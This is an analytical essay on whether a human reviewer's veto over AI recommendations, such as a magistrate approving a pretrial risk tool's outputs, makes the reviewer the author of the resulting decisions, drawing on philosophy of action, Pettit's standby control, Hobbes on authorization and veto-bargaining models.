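# Whether a human veto over AI recommendations makes the human the author of the decision

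## What a veto is and what it would mean to author a decision

In many organizations, an artificial intelligence (AI) system now processes the facts of a case and recommends a decision, such as detaining a defendant or ordering a scan for a patient. A person then accepts or refuses the recommendation. Engineers and lawyers often call this arrangement "human in the loop". A veto is the power to stop a recommended decision from taking effect, whether or not anyone ever uses it. The reviewer is the person who holds that power, whether a judge, clinician or officer. When a reviewer almost never refuses, it becomes unclear whether the decisions are still the reviewer's own.

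Suppose a magistrate decides whether people awaiting trial go home or to jail. For each defendant, a risk tool estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest and recommends release or detention. Over a year, the magistrate receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50. Those 50 decisions are plainly the magistrate's, but it is an open question whose the other 950 are.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a similar situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge and an algorithm both have access to a defendant's sentencing history, but each also has information the other lacks. The judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, and the algorithm draws on patterns in a large database of past defendants. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have turned up in court and stayed out of trouble, or by releasing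 someone who does not. The judge may also treat the recommendation as a default, which makes the judge less willing to depart from it.

In some of the 950 approvals, the magistrate may have listened, formed a view and found that the tool's recommendation matched it, while in others the magistrate may have just seen the word "detain" and signed. The magistrate might have released some of the defendants in that second group after spending ten minutes with the file. Both kinds of approval look the same in the court's records, where each appears as a signed order that matches the recommendation.

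### The veto criterion

The simplest answer is that all 950 belong to the magistrate, who could have refused any of them. This answer applies the veto criterion, which holds that a person authors a decision whenever they could have stopped it and did not. "Could" here means that the person had the authority to refuse and a working means of doing so, such as a box to tick or a button to press. It does not require that the person had time to read the file or would ever have been inclined to refuse. There may be good reasons to add such conditions, but doing so replaces the plain criterion with a stronger one that requires an effective veto, meaning a veto that its holder would in fact use in time if a recommendation were bad by their own standards.

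The plain form is attractive because an outsider can apply it without guessing what the magistrate was thinking. It also fits the magistrate's position, since a refusal in any of the 950 cases would have changed where the defendant slept that night.

The veto criterion is the claim that a veto is sufficient for authorship: if the magistrate could have stopped a detention and did not, then the magistrate authored it. This is easily confused with the claim that a veto is necessary, meaning that the magistrate authored a detention only if the magistrate could have stopped it. Someone can accept that a veto is necessary and still reject the criterion, just as a candidate has to be on the ballot to win an election but can be on it and lose. The magistrate held a veto over all 1,000 recommendations, so all of them meet the necessary condition. Only the claim of sufficiency implies an answer for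 the 950, and the dispute about AI recommendations is about that claim.

The criterion also allows the reviewer to share authorship, as two judges do when they write one opinion together. A defender of the criterion can accept that the tool's designers had a share in the 950, but must hold that all 950 were at least partly the magistrate's.

### Overriding and rubber-stamping

An override is a single use of the veto, in which the reviewer decides against the system's recommendation. For example, the system recommends detention and the magistrate releases the defendant. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The magistrate overrides 50 in 1,000, a rate of 5 percent, which could result from carelessness or from careful review of an excellent tool's recommendations.

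Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations in a way that would not change if the recommendations were bad. A magistrate would be rubber-stamping, for example, if a software fault replaced the tool's output with coin flips and the magistrate kept signing as usual. Because the definition depends on what the reviewer would do if the recommendations were bad, a reviewer can rubber-stamp a long run of good ones without anyone noticing, including the reviewer.

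Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when the magistrate sees "high risk" and doesn't read the page showing that prosecutors dropped the most serious charge. *Automation Complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency in clinicians, who may defer to a decision support system and set aside their own investigation and expertise. It also describes complacency, the mistaken assumption that an automated system is running smoothly and needs no watching.

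Automation bias is one of several reasons people rubber-stamp recommendations. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays a warning that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. It adds that some may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A magistrate with forty seconds per case might sign off on a recommendation even if they thoroughly distrust the tool.

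### Authorship, liability and blame

A person authors a decision when it is attributable to their own judgment. They need not work alone. A magistrate who takes the tool's estimate seriously, weighs it against what the defendant said in court and then orders detention has authored the order, much as a doctor who reads a colleague's report can still make the diagnosis. Authorship is easy to confuse with causing a decision, signing it, being liable for it or taking the blame for it, partly because all of these often fall to the same person in a detention order.

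A person can cause a detention or sign the order for it without having judged the case. A clerk who types the wrong birth date into the tool may cause a detention without having judged the defendant. A magistrate who fails to refuse is also a cause, in the sense that a refusal would have changed the outcome, but so is a defense lawyer who forgets to mention that the defendant has a job. A signature shows who had the authority to make the order valid, but a magistrate can sign a stack of orders without reading the names.

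Liability is a question of who must answer in law, and a person can be liable for a decision without being its author. The reverse is also possible, because legislators and courts assign liability for their own reasons, such as making sure that an injured person has somebody to sue. An employer can owe damages for a delivery driver's carelessness without having decided anything about the journey. American judges are generally immune from damages suits over their rulings, even those they reasoned out in detail.

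Blame needs more care, since people readily take it as a sign of who decided. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents in automated systems and the news coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. On her account, this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

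One of her cases involves a person with a veto. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that software which might have braked automatically had been off. The driver may have deserved some of the blame, since she was reportedly streaming a television show. But her failing was inattention, and nobody supposes that she decided to keep driving at a pedestrian. By the veto criterion she still authored the car's decision to keep going, because she could have braked and did not.

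The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is less clear-cut, because the operators made a bad decision of their own. They shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a reading that was misleading. The operators were not responsible for the control room's layout or for the plant management's habit of ignoring clogged filters, yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

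Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were brought against its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians' ignorance may well bear on authorship, but the timing of the publicity cannot, so if blame depends on that timing, it is a poor guide to whose judgment a decision expressed.

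Elish's argument covers only public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. A reviewer whom everyone blames may still be the author. An author can also escape blame entirely, as when a magistrate who had privately decided to detain someone points to the tool's score after the case goes wrong.

### Approval-required and stop-if-needed vetoes

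Vetoes differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In an approval-required arrangement, the recommendation has no effect until the reviewer approves it, so a magistrate must sign before anyone goes to jail on the tool's advice. In a stop-if-needed arrangement, the system acts unless the reviewer steps in.

*AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, applies an approval-required rule to refusals. The system may line up cases for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". The human role in that design is larger than a veto, since a person also sets weights that the system uses and can ask why it reached a result. A bare approval-required veto looks more like a feature Elish describes, which Tesla proposed in 2015, where the car would plan a lane change and the driver would approve it by clicking the turn signal.

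The Uber safety driver had a stop-if-needed veto, and the operators of some weapons have one too. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes "operator-supervised" systems. Operators can override these systems, but once activated, the systems can select and engage targets without further input. The vocabulary is not entirely settled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate "operator-supervised" with neighboring terms, and describes an update of the directive as pending.

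Suppose the magistrate's court changes its procedure so that every recommendation takes effect at five o'clock unless the magistrate objects. The magistrate raises the same 50 objections, and the same people go to jail. Before the change, the magistrate approved the other 950 recommendations, however hastily. Now they take effect without approval, and the magistrate may have been asleep for a few of them. The veto criterion treats the two procedures alike, because under both the magistrate could have stopped these decisions and did not. Anyone who thinks the magistrate has lost authorship of even one decision through the change must base authorship on something besides the power to refuse. A defender of the criterion can reply that a magistrate who knows about the five o'clock rule and doesn't object has also made a choice, though this reply is more convincing if the magistrate was awake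 to object.

Actual procedures can fall between the two. A screen with an "approve all" button formally requires approval but works almost like stop-if-needed in use. Some courts go further and authorize another agency to release people before any judge sees them. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* notes that risk assessments can guide these delegated decisions, under policies that local officials set in advance. A judge could author at most the policy in such cases, because no judge has yet looked at the case itself.

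### Who institutions say decided

The question matters in practice because institutions tend to point to the person with the last word when asked who decided. For courts like the magistrate's, the R Street Institute's guide gives the standard assurance that risk assessments are "not meant to replace professional judgment or judicial discretion". US aviation rules, which Elish quotes, make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

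The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant challenged a judge's use at sentencing of a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to explain what else independently supported the sentence. The court noted the state corrections department's prediction that its own staff would disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases, and wrote that it expected judges to "exercise discretion" as well.

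Military commanders give the same kind of answer. In March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. He added that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the worry that officers who supposedly review every target may rely too heavily on the system. AI companies face a version of the same problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people there still make the most important go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but warns that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the reviewing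 to more AI agents.

All of these assurances may correctly describe who holds formal authority. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that a human operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the operator's judgment by redistributing attention and confidence. If "a human decides" means only that a human could have refused, the assurance is no stronger than the veto criterion it rests on.

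Who authored a decision matters to the people it affects. A defendant who asks why she is in jail wants somebody's reasons, and a magistrate who rubber-stamped the order has none to offer beyond the printout. Authorship also matters for correcting mistakes. The court should retrain or replace the magistrate if a run of bad detentions came from the magistrate's judgment, but examine the tool's data and its cutoff for "high risk" if they came from the tool. Saadeh and colleagues describe how human judgment and the tool's output become hard to separate in hospitals. Vendors sell a product as decision support, and clinicians under pressure to work faster adopt its recommendations with little assessment of their own, so the product in effect replaces the decision it was meant to inform. At that point, they argue, no one can assign responsibility for what happens to the patient.

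## Whether control that is never used is still control

A defender of the veto criterion still has to explain how a power that the magistrate never used in the 950 approved cases could make those decisions the magistrate's own. The most promising explanation comes from the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. The argument has three premises:

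1. A person can control a process without touching it, provided that they stand ready to step in.
2. A reviewer who holds a veto stands in this relation to the system's recommendations.
3. Whoever controls whether a decision takes effect is an author of that decision.

If all three are true, the magistrate is an author of every one of the 950 decisions, including those signed in a hurry.

### The coasting driver

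The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example of control that is never used in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A car is rolling downhill under gravity alone, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brakes. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and "was in a position to do so more or less effectively".

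Frankfurt argued against the theory that a movement counts as an action because the right mental states, such as a desire or an intention, caused it. That theory has trouble with a climber who wants to let go of the rope holding his companion, is so horrified by the thought that he trembles, and loses his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop his companion on purpose. He lacked control at the moment the rope slipped. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) defends Frankfurt's alternative and describes guidance as a passive form of control. He points out that defining action in terms of control would be circular if controlling a movement always meant doing something further.

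Frankfurt set two conditions, and a reviewer can meet either one without the other. To be in a position to intervene, the magistrate needs the authority to refuse, a working button and enough time to press it before the defendant goes to jail. To be prepared to intervene, the magistrate must be disposed to refuse if the recommendation is bad. A magistrate who has resolved to sign everything is not prepared, even with ample time for each file. The veto criterion requires only the authority and the means. Frankfurt's example of the driver therefore supports a more demanding criterion, close to what the previous section called an effective veto.

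A defender of the plain criterion might cite the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that preparedness doesn't matter. Mele argued that neither of Frankfurt's conditions is necessary, and *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter 2023) describes the two variations he used. In one, a mind-reading demon would paralyze the driver if he tried to intervene. In the other, the driver is reckless and has decided to keep coasting no matter what. Mele concluded that both drivers are still coasting purposively. But he also supposed that the driver intends to coast, and a magistrate who signs without reading has no comparable intention about the defendant. The variations are more relevant to a magistrate who heard the case and wanted the defendant detained. That magistrate plausibly authored the detention even if the override button was broken and nobody knew, because the authorship comes from the magistrate's judgment,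 not from the veto.

Carter defends Frankfurt by reading "prepared" as "able". Suppose the reckless driver means to drive off a cliff, but brakes when he sees his family across the road. Carter infers that he was prepared to intervene all along, since the brakes worked and he could use them. If that were right, Frankfurt's two conditions would be the same, and the plain veto criterion would be much more plausible. But the example is persuasive because the driver does brake. If he had driven into his family with working brakes, it would be strange to call him prepared. A better lesson is that preparedness comes in degrees. A magistrate who signs almost anything might still refuse to jail a ten-year-old, and so be prepared to stop an absurd recommendation but not an ordinary bad one.

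### Black and Jones

Nine years before he wrote about the driver, Frankfurt described another person with an unused power to intervene, and that example seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In the example, Black wants Jones to do something, which in a common version is to kill Smith. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he will manipulate Jones's brain to make him do it only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought it clear that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although Black had left him no alternative.

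In this comparison, the reviewer is in Black's position and the AI system is in Jones's. Black is prepared to intervene and able to do so very effectively, so he meets the same two conditions as the coasting driver. Yet it would be odd to say that Black killed Smith. By the same reasoning, a magistrate who was ready to stop a detention but never needed to did not thereby detain anyone. Frankfurt's verdict was about Jones, and it allows that Black may be guilty too. But any guilt Black has seems to come from wanting Smith dead and scheming to bring about his death.

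The comparison is imperfect, partly because Black would force an act that guarantees Smith's death, while a reviewer can only block a decision they object to. This difference matters less when there are only two options, since a magistrate who refuses to detain someone releases them. It matters more for a clinician, who can refuse a recommended drug and still have to find a better one.

The reviewer is more like a neighbor, Green, who can lock Jones's gun cabinet from a phone. If Green knows what Jones is planning, thinks it over and leaves the cabinet unlocked, Green has decided that Jones may go ahead. If Green never looks at the phone, Green has the same power to lock the cabinet but has decided nothing about Smith.

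Black also does nothing, whereas a magistrate in a court that requires approval has to sign each order. Black is more like the magistrate whose court lets every recommendation take effect at five o'clock without a signature. How much a signature adds depends partly on the power of whoever framed the proposal, which the next section discusses.

The last difference is that Jones is a responsible agent, who has reasons and can answer for them, and an AI system may not be. In the driver's case, the only other thing moving the car is gravity, which no one would call the author of the trip. Someone who thinks AI systems are more like gravity than like Jones should therefore find the driver the better comparison. This gives skeptics about AI agency some reason to favor the veto criterion, but the reason isn't conclusive, because an outcome may have no author. When a boulder rolls past a hiker who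 could have stopped it, the lack of another author doesn't make the hiker the author of where it lands.

### Whether Frankfurt can have both

In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two positions are incompatible. The 1969 argument requires that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith. He must kill him either for his own reasons or because Black makes him. But if Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones can no longer adjust or inhibit his own movements, so by the 1978 account he isn't guiding them and the killing is not his action. Di Nucci compares saying that Jones killed Smith in this case to blaming a police officer's baton for the blow. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, even though Smith would still have died, and the example no longer shows that someone can be responsible without having an alternative.

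John Martin Fischer had raised part of this doubt in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), writing that it was unclear whether Jones would be acting at all if Black's device took over. Fischer still argued that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control.

One reply to Di Nucci is that Black could grab the wheel just long enough to steer Jones onto the right exit, then let him drive the rest of the way. Di Nucci answers that Jones was about to go somewhere else, so he would turn around once he had the wheel back. Black would then have to either keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over, or stand watch again, which recreates the original situation.

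The part of the paper most relevant to vetoes is a footnote in which Di Nucci suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part in the killing even when he does nothing, because he keeps the capacity to intervene, correct or inhibit what Jones does. Di Nucci doesn't develop the suggestion, but it is what a defender of the veto criterion needs. If readiness to step in is a way of taking part, then a ready reviewer takes part in every decision they let through. The defender must then also accept that Black takes part in the killing. Someone who finds that absurd cannot use the coasting driver to show that magistrates author what they leave alone, unless they find a relevant difference between the two cases.

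The conflict doesn't show which of the two positions to give up. Di Nucci would keep guidance, partly because he finds it intuitive that a manipulated Jones isn't acting. One can share that intuition and still doubt the footnote, because even if Jones isn't acting while Black controls his brain, it doesn't follow that Black is acting while he merely watches.

### Breathing and the capacity to intervene

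Several later philosophers have made the capacity to intervene central to their accounts of action. *Agentially Controlled Action* calls these accounts "mere capacity views" and criticizes them all. Helen Steward, for example, holds that a dancer's movements are her own because she could stop, reverse or redirect them at any moment, even while paying no attention to how she moves. Yair Levy requires an agent to have both the capacity and the opportunity to stop or continue a movement intentionally. These accounts suit a veto better than Frankfurt's does because they concern the power to stop something as well as keep it on course.

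Di Nucci's own version also requires knowledge for an action to be *intentional*. If someone returns a missed call from an unknown number and reaches a friend who changed phones yesterday, they called the number intentionally but did not intentionally call the friend. Likewise, a magistrate might intentionally approve the next order in the queue without intentionally jailing a man whose main charge prosecutors had dropped.

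*Agentially Controlled Action* uses breathing as an objection to capacity views. Most of the time the brainstem controls a person's breathing, adjusting the depth and rhythm of each breath to keep oxygen at the right level. The person can take over at any time, and when the automatic system falls too far behind, they feel short of breath and usually step in. A capacity view therefore has to count every ordinary breath as something the person does, and perhaps even the breaths of a sleeper, who may wake and gasp if something goes wrong. Yet philosophers on both sides of the debate use ordinary breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action.

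Breathing poses a problem for the veto criterion, because a risk tool resembles the brainstem more than it resembles gravity. The tool takes in information, compares it with a target and produces a suitable output without the magistrate's involvement. If the power to take over breathing does not make ordinary breaths a person's own doing, it is hard to see why the power to refuse the tool's decisions should make them the magistrate's own.

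Di Nucci and Levy both anticipated such cases and noted that control over these movements is limited, since nobody can hold off blinking or breathing forever. The paper replies that a determined person could manage their own posture indefinitely, despite the discomfort, and that ordinary posture is still not an action. Requiring that the agent be aware of their power to intervene does not help either. If the awareness must be conscious, a driver who changes gear without thinking about what could go wrong no longer counts as controlling the gears. If it is enough that the driver could call the power to mind, breathing also meets the requirement.

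The paper proposes instead that control consists of small interventions that actually happen. It draws on work by the philosophers Wayne Wu and Denis Buehler on attention, and by Chandra Sripada on the decisions, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds, that people make while they act. On this view, the coasting driver was in control because she was watching the road and repeatedly judging that the car needed no correction. If she had shut her eyes or become absorbed in thinking about an argument she'd had at work, she would no longer have been in control, even with her foot an inch from the brake.

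Both sides can therefore agree about a magistrate who reads and considers each file but leaves the recommendation alone, since that magistrate is paying attention and able to intervene. They disagree about a magistrate who leaves most files unread but would notice and step in if something looked wrong. The breathing example counts against saying that this second magistrate is in control, though not decisively. Breathing is a bodily process whose target the person didn't choose and usually can't state. A magistrate, by contrast, might have definite standards for detention and have arranged to hear about any case that seems to violate them. Calling such a person a mere bystander seems too harsh, even if they didn't judge each case.

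### Control held in reserve

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has given the fullest account of control by someone who does nothing. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* uses the terms "virtual" and "standby" control. Pettit is writing about political freedom, which he understands as not being subject to another person's will. One person has standby control over another's choice if the first could hinder it should they want to. Pettit's example is a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close any of them. People may walk through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them, so the doorkeeper is "ultimately in charge".

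In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) makes the same point about an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time and chooses not to. He adds that the employer must know about this power, because someone who doesn't realize they have the means to interfere cannot, strictly, interfere. By that standard, a veto gives no control to a magistrate who doesn't know that the software accepts objections.

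Pettit's examples support the idea that unused power can be real control, but they also undermine the inference from control to authorship. Suppose the worker writes a letter to a newspaper and the employer lets it pass. On Pettit's account, the employer controlled whether the worker could write freely, and the worker is less free because of that power. But the opinions and reasons in the letter are still the worker's own. Similarly, a magistrate may control whether the tool's recommendations take effect without having supplied the judgment in any of them.

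Counting every unused power as control also means that a great many people have control. Thomas Simpson raised a political version of this worry, arguing that if the people can control the state, they have dominating control over every individual in it. Lovett and Pettit reply to him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. In the magistrate's case, a chief judge could have taken the case off the magistrate's list that morning, and county officials could have switched the tool off. If the ability to stop a detention were enough for authorship, they would be its authors too, though none of them had heard of the defendant. A defender of the veto criterion can accept joint authorship, as the previous section allowed, but if authorship were this widespread, the defendant would learn almost nothing from it about whose judgment put her in jail.

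Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that standby control explains the *resilience* of a pattern, meaning why the pattern would continue if something disturbed it. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball off course, so the posts never touch it. The posts explain why the ball would keep to its line if something disturbed it, but not why it started rolling or why it continues in a straight line. Pettit calls the posts "standby causes".

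A vigilant magistrate might play the same part in a court. If the tool began to malfunction, the magistrate would catch the bad recommendations and keep the court's detentions within acceptable bounds. That readiness would explain why the court's record is reliably good, but not why the tool recommended detaining a particular woman. So it is easier to call a magistrate with standby control the author of the overall pattern of decisions than the author of each one.

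The posts work because they stand in the ball's way, but a person needs some signal that it's time to act. Pettit mainly applies the idea to self-interest. He supposes that people mostly follow habit and custom without calculating their own advantage, but that "alarm bells" make them stop and think when following custom is about to seriously harm their interests. The alarm might be an unfamiliar situation, a past bad experience with similar ones, or the sight of other people doing better. A magistrate would need comparable alarms, such as a high risk score for someone with no record, or the news that a neighboring court releases most people whom the tool recommends detaining. Without them, even a magistrate who was sincerely willing to intervene would never do so.

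### Authorizing the tool in advance

A second argument for the magistrate's authorship relies on earlier consent instead of the power to veto later. Thomas Hobbes developed the underlying idea in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He calls a representative the "actor" and the person who owns the representative's words and actions the "author". If an estate agent sells a house on the owner's instructions, the sale binds the owner as if the owner had made it in person, even if the owner is absent and doesn't know that the sale is taking place that day. Hobbes adds that people who limit what their representative may do don't own anything the representative does beyond those limits.

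Suppose the magistrate tests the tool before relying on it. They spend a month deciding 300 old cases without seeing the scores, and then compare the results. The tool disagrees with them in 12 cases. After rereading those files, the magistrate concludes that the tool was usually right. They decide to follow it from then on, except in domestic violence cases, where it seemed weak. That policy comes from the magistrate's own judgment, and every later detention under it follows from the policy. The magistrate may well have judged better in adopting it than they would have in deciding each case separately at the end of a long day.

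This is a good argument that the magistrate is the author of the policy, but it is less certain that it extends to individual decisions. For Hobbes, owning an action mainly means being bound by it and answerable for it, which is closer to liability than to authorship. Authorship therefore requires that the magistrate's judgment extend to the particular case, and how far it extends depends on the policy. If the policy is to release everyone charged with stealing goods worth less than $50, the magistrate has in effect already decided all such cases, on grounds they can state. If the policy is to do what the tool recommends, the magistrate has left the grounds to the tool, and may know roughly how many people it will recommend detaining, but not which people or why. A defendant who asks for a reason can be told that the tool has a good record, but that is a reason to trust the tool and at best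 an indirect reason to jail her.

People often rely on indirect reasons. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test trusts the test's track record and usually cannot reconstruct the chemistry. But the doctor still decides what to do about the result, while a magistrate who follows the tool's recommendation hands over that step as well. The handover is only partial when the magistrate applies the domestic violence exception, because doing so draws on the magistrate's view about a kind of case, and more of the decision is therefore theirs.

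Hobbes's limit on commissions matters here too, because software changes. The magistrate tested one version of the tool on 300 old cases. If the vendor retrains it the following spring, those results no longer show how well it performs, and a magistrate who keeps deferring without checking is relying on a judgment about the earlier version.

The argument is weakest for a reviewer who never chose the tool. If county officials bought it and told every magistrate to use it, the officials authored the policy of relying on it. In Hobbes's terms, a magistrate who has never tested the tool then looks more like an actor carrying out the county's commission than an author giving one.

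Staying in the job does not make the magistrate the author of the detentions the tool recommends. A magistrate who stays because of a mortgage has judged that the salary is worth having, which is not a judgment about the tool or about anyone it recommends detaining. A defender could still say that staying authorizes the tool, and Hobbes would probably have agreed. He held that promises made out of fear can bind, and that people who submit to a conqueror to save their lives authorize what the conqueror does. That may be defensible as an account of who owes obedience to whom, but it sets too low a standard for authorship.

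The assigned magistrate can still become an author of the policy later, for example by watching the tool for six months, looking into the cases that troubled them, and concluding that they would have chosen it themselves. A magistrate who picked the tool from a sales brochure has authored very little by doing so. Authorship depends on whether the person has judged the tool and would change their mind if it got worse.

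That last condition connects the two arguments. Pettit quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that an act done from habit can still be rational because conscious reasoning would at once override the habit if it stopped serving the person's desires. Similarly, a policy of deferring to a tool continues to express the magistrate's judgment only as long as the magistrate would notice if the tool were failing and stop deferring.

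A defender of the veto can therefore keep the main lesson of the coasting driver, that a disposition to intervene can give a person control even if they never act on it. A magistrate who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row may have been in control throughout, but another with the same authority, software and record may have been disposed to sign whatever appeared. We cannot tell them apart from the veto alone or from a philosophical theory of control. Pettit treats it as an empirical question whether his alarm bells would really make people stop and think. Whether reviewers would intervene is also an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from what judges, clinicians and targeting staff do when a recommendation is bad.

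## Approving a proposal compared with making one

If the evidence showed that the magistrate reads every file and would refuse any recommendation that was bad by their own standards, that would rule out rubber-stamping. But somebody else would still choose what the magistrate gets to approve. A proposer who knows how much the magistrate will tolerate can ask for exactly that much and get it every time.

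### The agenda-setter model

The standard account of this power comes from research on local budgets. In many American communities, a school board or public agency proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. They can't propose a different figure, and if they vote no, spending reverts to a level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what a proposer who wants as much spending as possible would ask for. Such a proposer can be sincere. Their example is a school superintendent who believes the community needs better schools.

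*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) presents a simpler version with one proposer and one reviewer, which can be adapted to the magistrate's court with a small change. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the court supervises a defendant before trial, where 0 means no conditions and 100 means jail. The magistrate thinks 50, a weekly meeting with an officer, is right for this defendant. The agency that runs the tool would like 90, which is close to house arrest. The magistrate can approve or refuse the agency's proposal but cannot amend it. If the magistrate refuses, the defendant gets only a monthly phone call, which is 20 on the scale.

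Refusing leaves the magistrate 30 points from their ideal of 50, so if they care only about that distance, they will accept anything from 20 to 80. In general, when the reviewer's ideal is *p* and the fallback *q* is below it, the reviewer accepts anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. The agency proposes 80, the acceptable point closest to its own ideal, and the magistrate approves, although 80 is no better for them than 20. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, but an agency that didn't want to rely on this could propose 79.

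The magistrate in this court never refuses a recommendation, but is paying attention and would have refused 81. It is hard to say whether 80 is a bad recommendation by the magistrate's standards, because it is far stricter than they wanted, but refusing it would gain them nothing.

Now suppose the county changes its rule so that a defendant gets a meeting every ten days if the magistrate refuses, which is 45 on the scale. A refusal now leaves the magistrate only 5 points from their ideal, so they accept nothing above 55, and the agency has to propose 55.

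| Result if the magistrate refuses | What the magistrate accepts | What the agency proposes | Distance from the magistrate's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |

The magistrate's views, authority and override rate of zero are the same in every row. Only the fallback changes, and it determines whether the veto keeps the agency close to the magistrate's view or lets it have everything it wants. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". In their example, a highway department proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even if a cheaper bridge would suit them better.

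Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon. The state let each district raise an amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916 and growing by 6 percent a year. Many districts had spent so little in 1916 that a no vote would leave them with almost nothing. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would end up spending more than similar ones that could raise a generous amount without a vote, because their voters would approve a large budget rather than be left with almost none.

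A court could create the same pressure by accident. If a refused recommendation goes back into a queue for two weeks while the defendant waits in jail, a magistrate who favors weekly meetings may well approve a recommendation of house arrest.

In this model, the proposer's advantage depends on the rule against amendments. A magistrate who can cross out 80 and write 50 will get 50, and many judges can do that. The proposer also loses the advantage when jail and release are the only possible outcomes, because a magistrate who refuses one gets the other. The advantage returns if someone narrows the list of options, as US immigration officials did with a detention tool discussed later.

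Real reviewers may also be less compliant than those in the model. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Cameron and McCarty report that people sometimes refuse stingy offers they would gain by accepting, and that proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. They caution that the game only partly resembles a veto. Still, an agency might be wise to propose 70 if pride could lead the magistrate to refuse a less generous proposal.

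Where the model does apply, the question of authorship has to be more specific. The magistrate's choice of 80 over 20 was their own, but the agency made sure they couldn't choose 50. If the defendant asks why she is under near house arrest instead of meeting an officer once a week, the magistrate can only say that weekly meetings weren't on offer. A defender of the veto criterion can still call the magistrate a joint author, but the agency supplied the reasons for the part the defendant is complaining about.

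### Vetoes that work without being used

The defender's better reply is that the magistrate's veto changed the result even though the magistrate never used it. The agency would have imposed 90 without the veto, but it proposed 80 in one case and 55 in the other. People who expect a refusal adjust their proposals to avoid it, an effect political scientists call anticipated reactions. The result also depends on the magistrate's opinions. If the magistrate's ideal fell from 50 to 45 while the fallback stayed at 20, the most they would accept would fall from 80 to 70, and so would the proposal.

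Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't infer how powerful a veto is from how often it is used. If both sides know each other's preferences, vetoes never happen, however much the threat of one changes policy. They happen when the proposer is unsure what the reviewer will accept. Suppose the agency doesn't know whether today's magistrate has an ideal of 50 and will accept 80, or has an ideal of 40 and will accept only 60. A proposal of 60 will pass either way, while a proposal of 80 gets the agency more if accepted but leaves it with 20 if refused. The agency does better on average by proposing 80 whenever the chance of facing the stricter magistrate is below one in three. The magistrate will veto some of these proposals, more because the agency gambled than because the magistrate's power grew.

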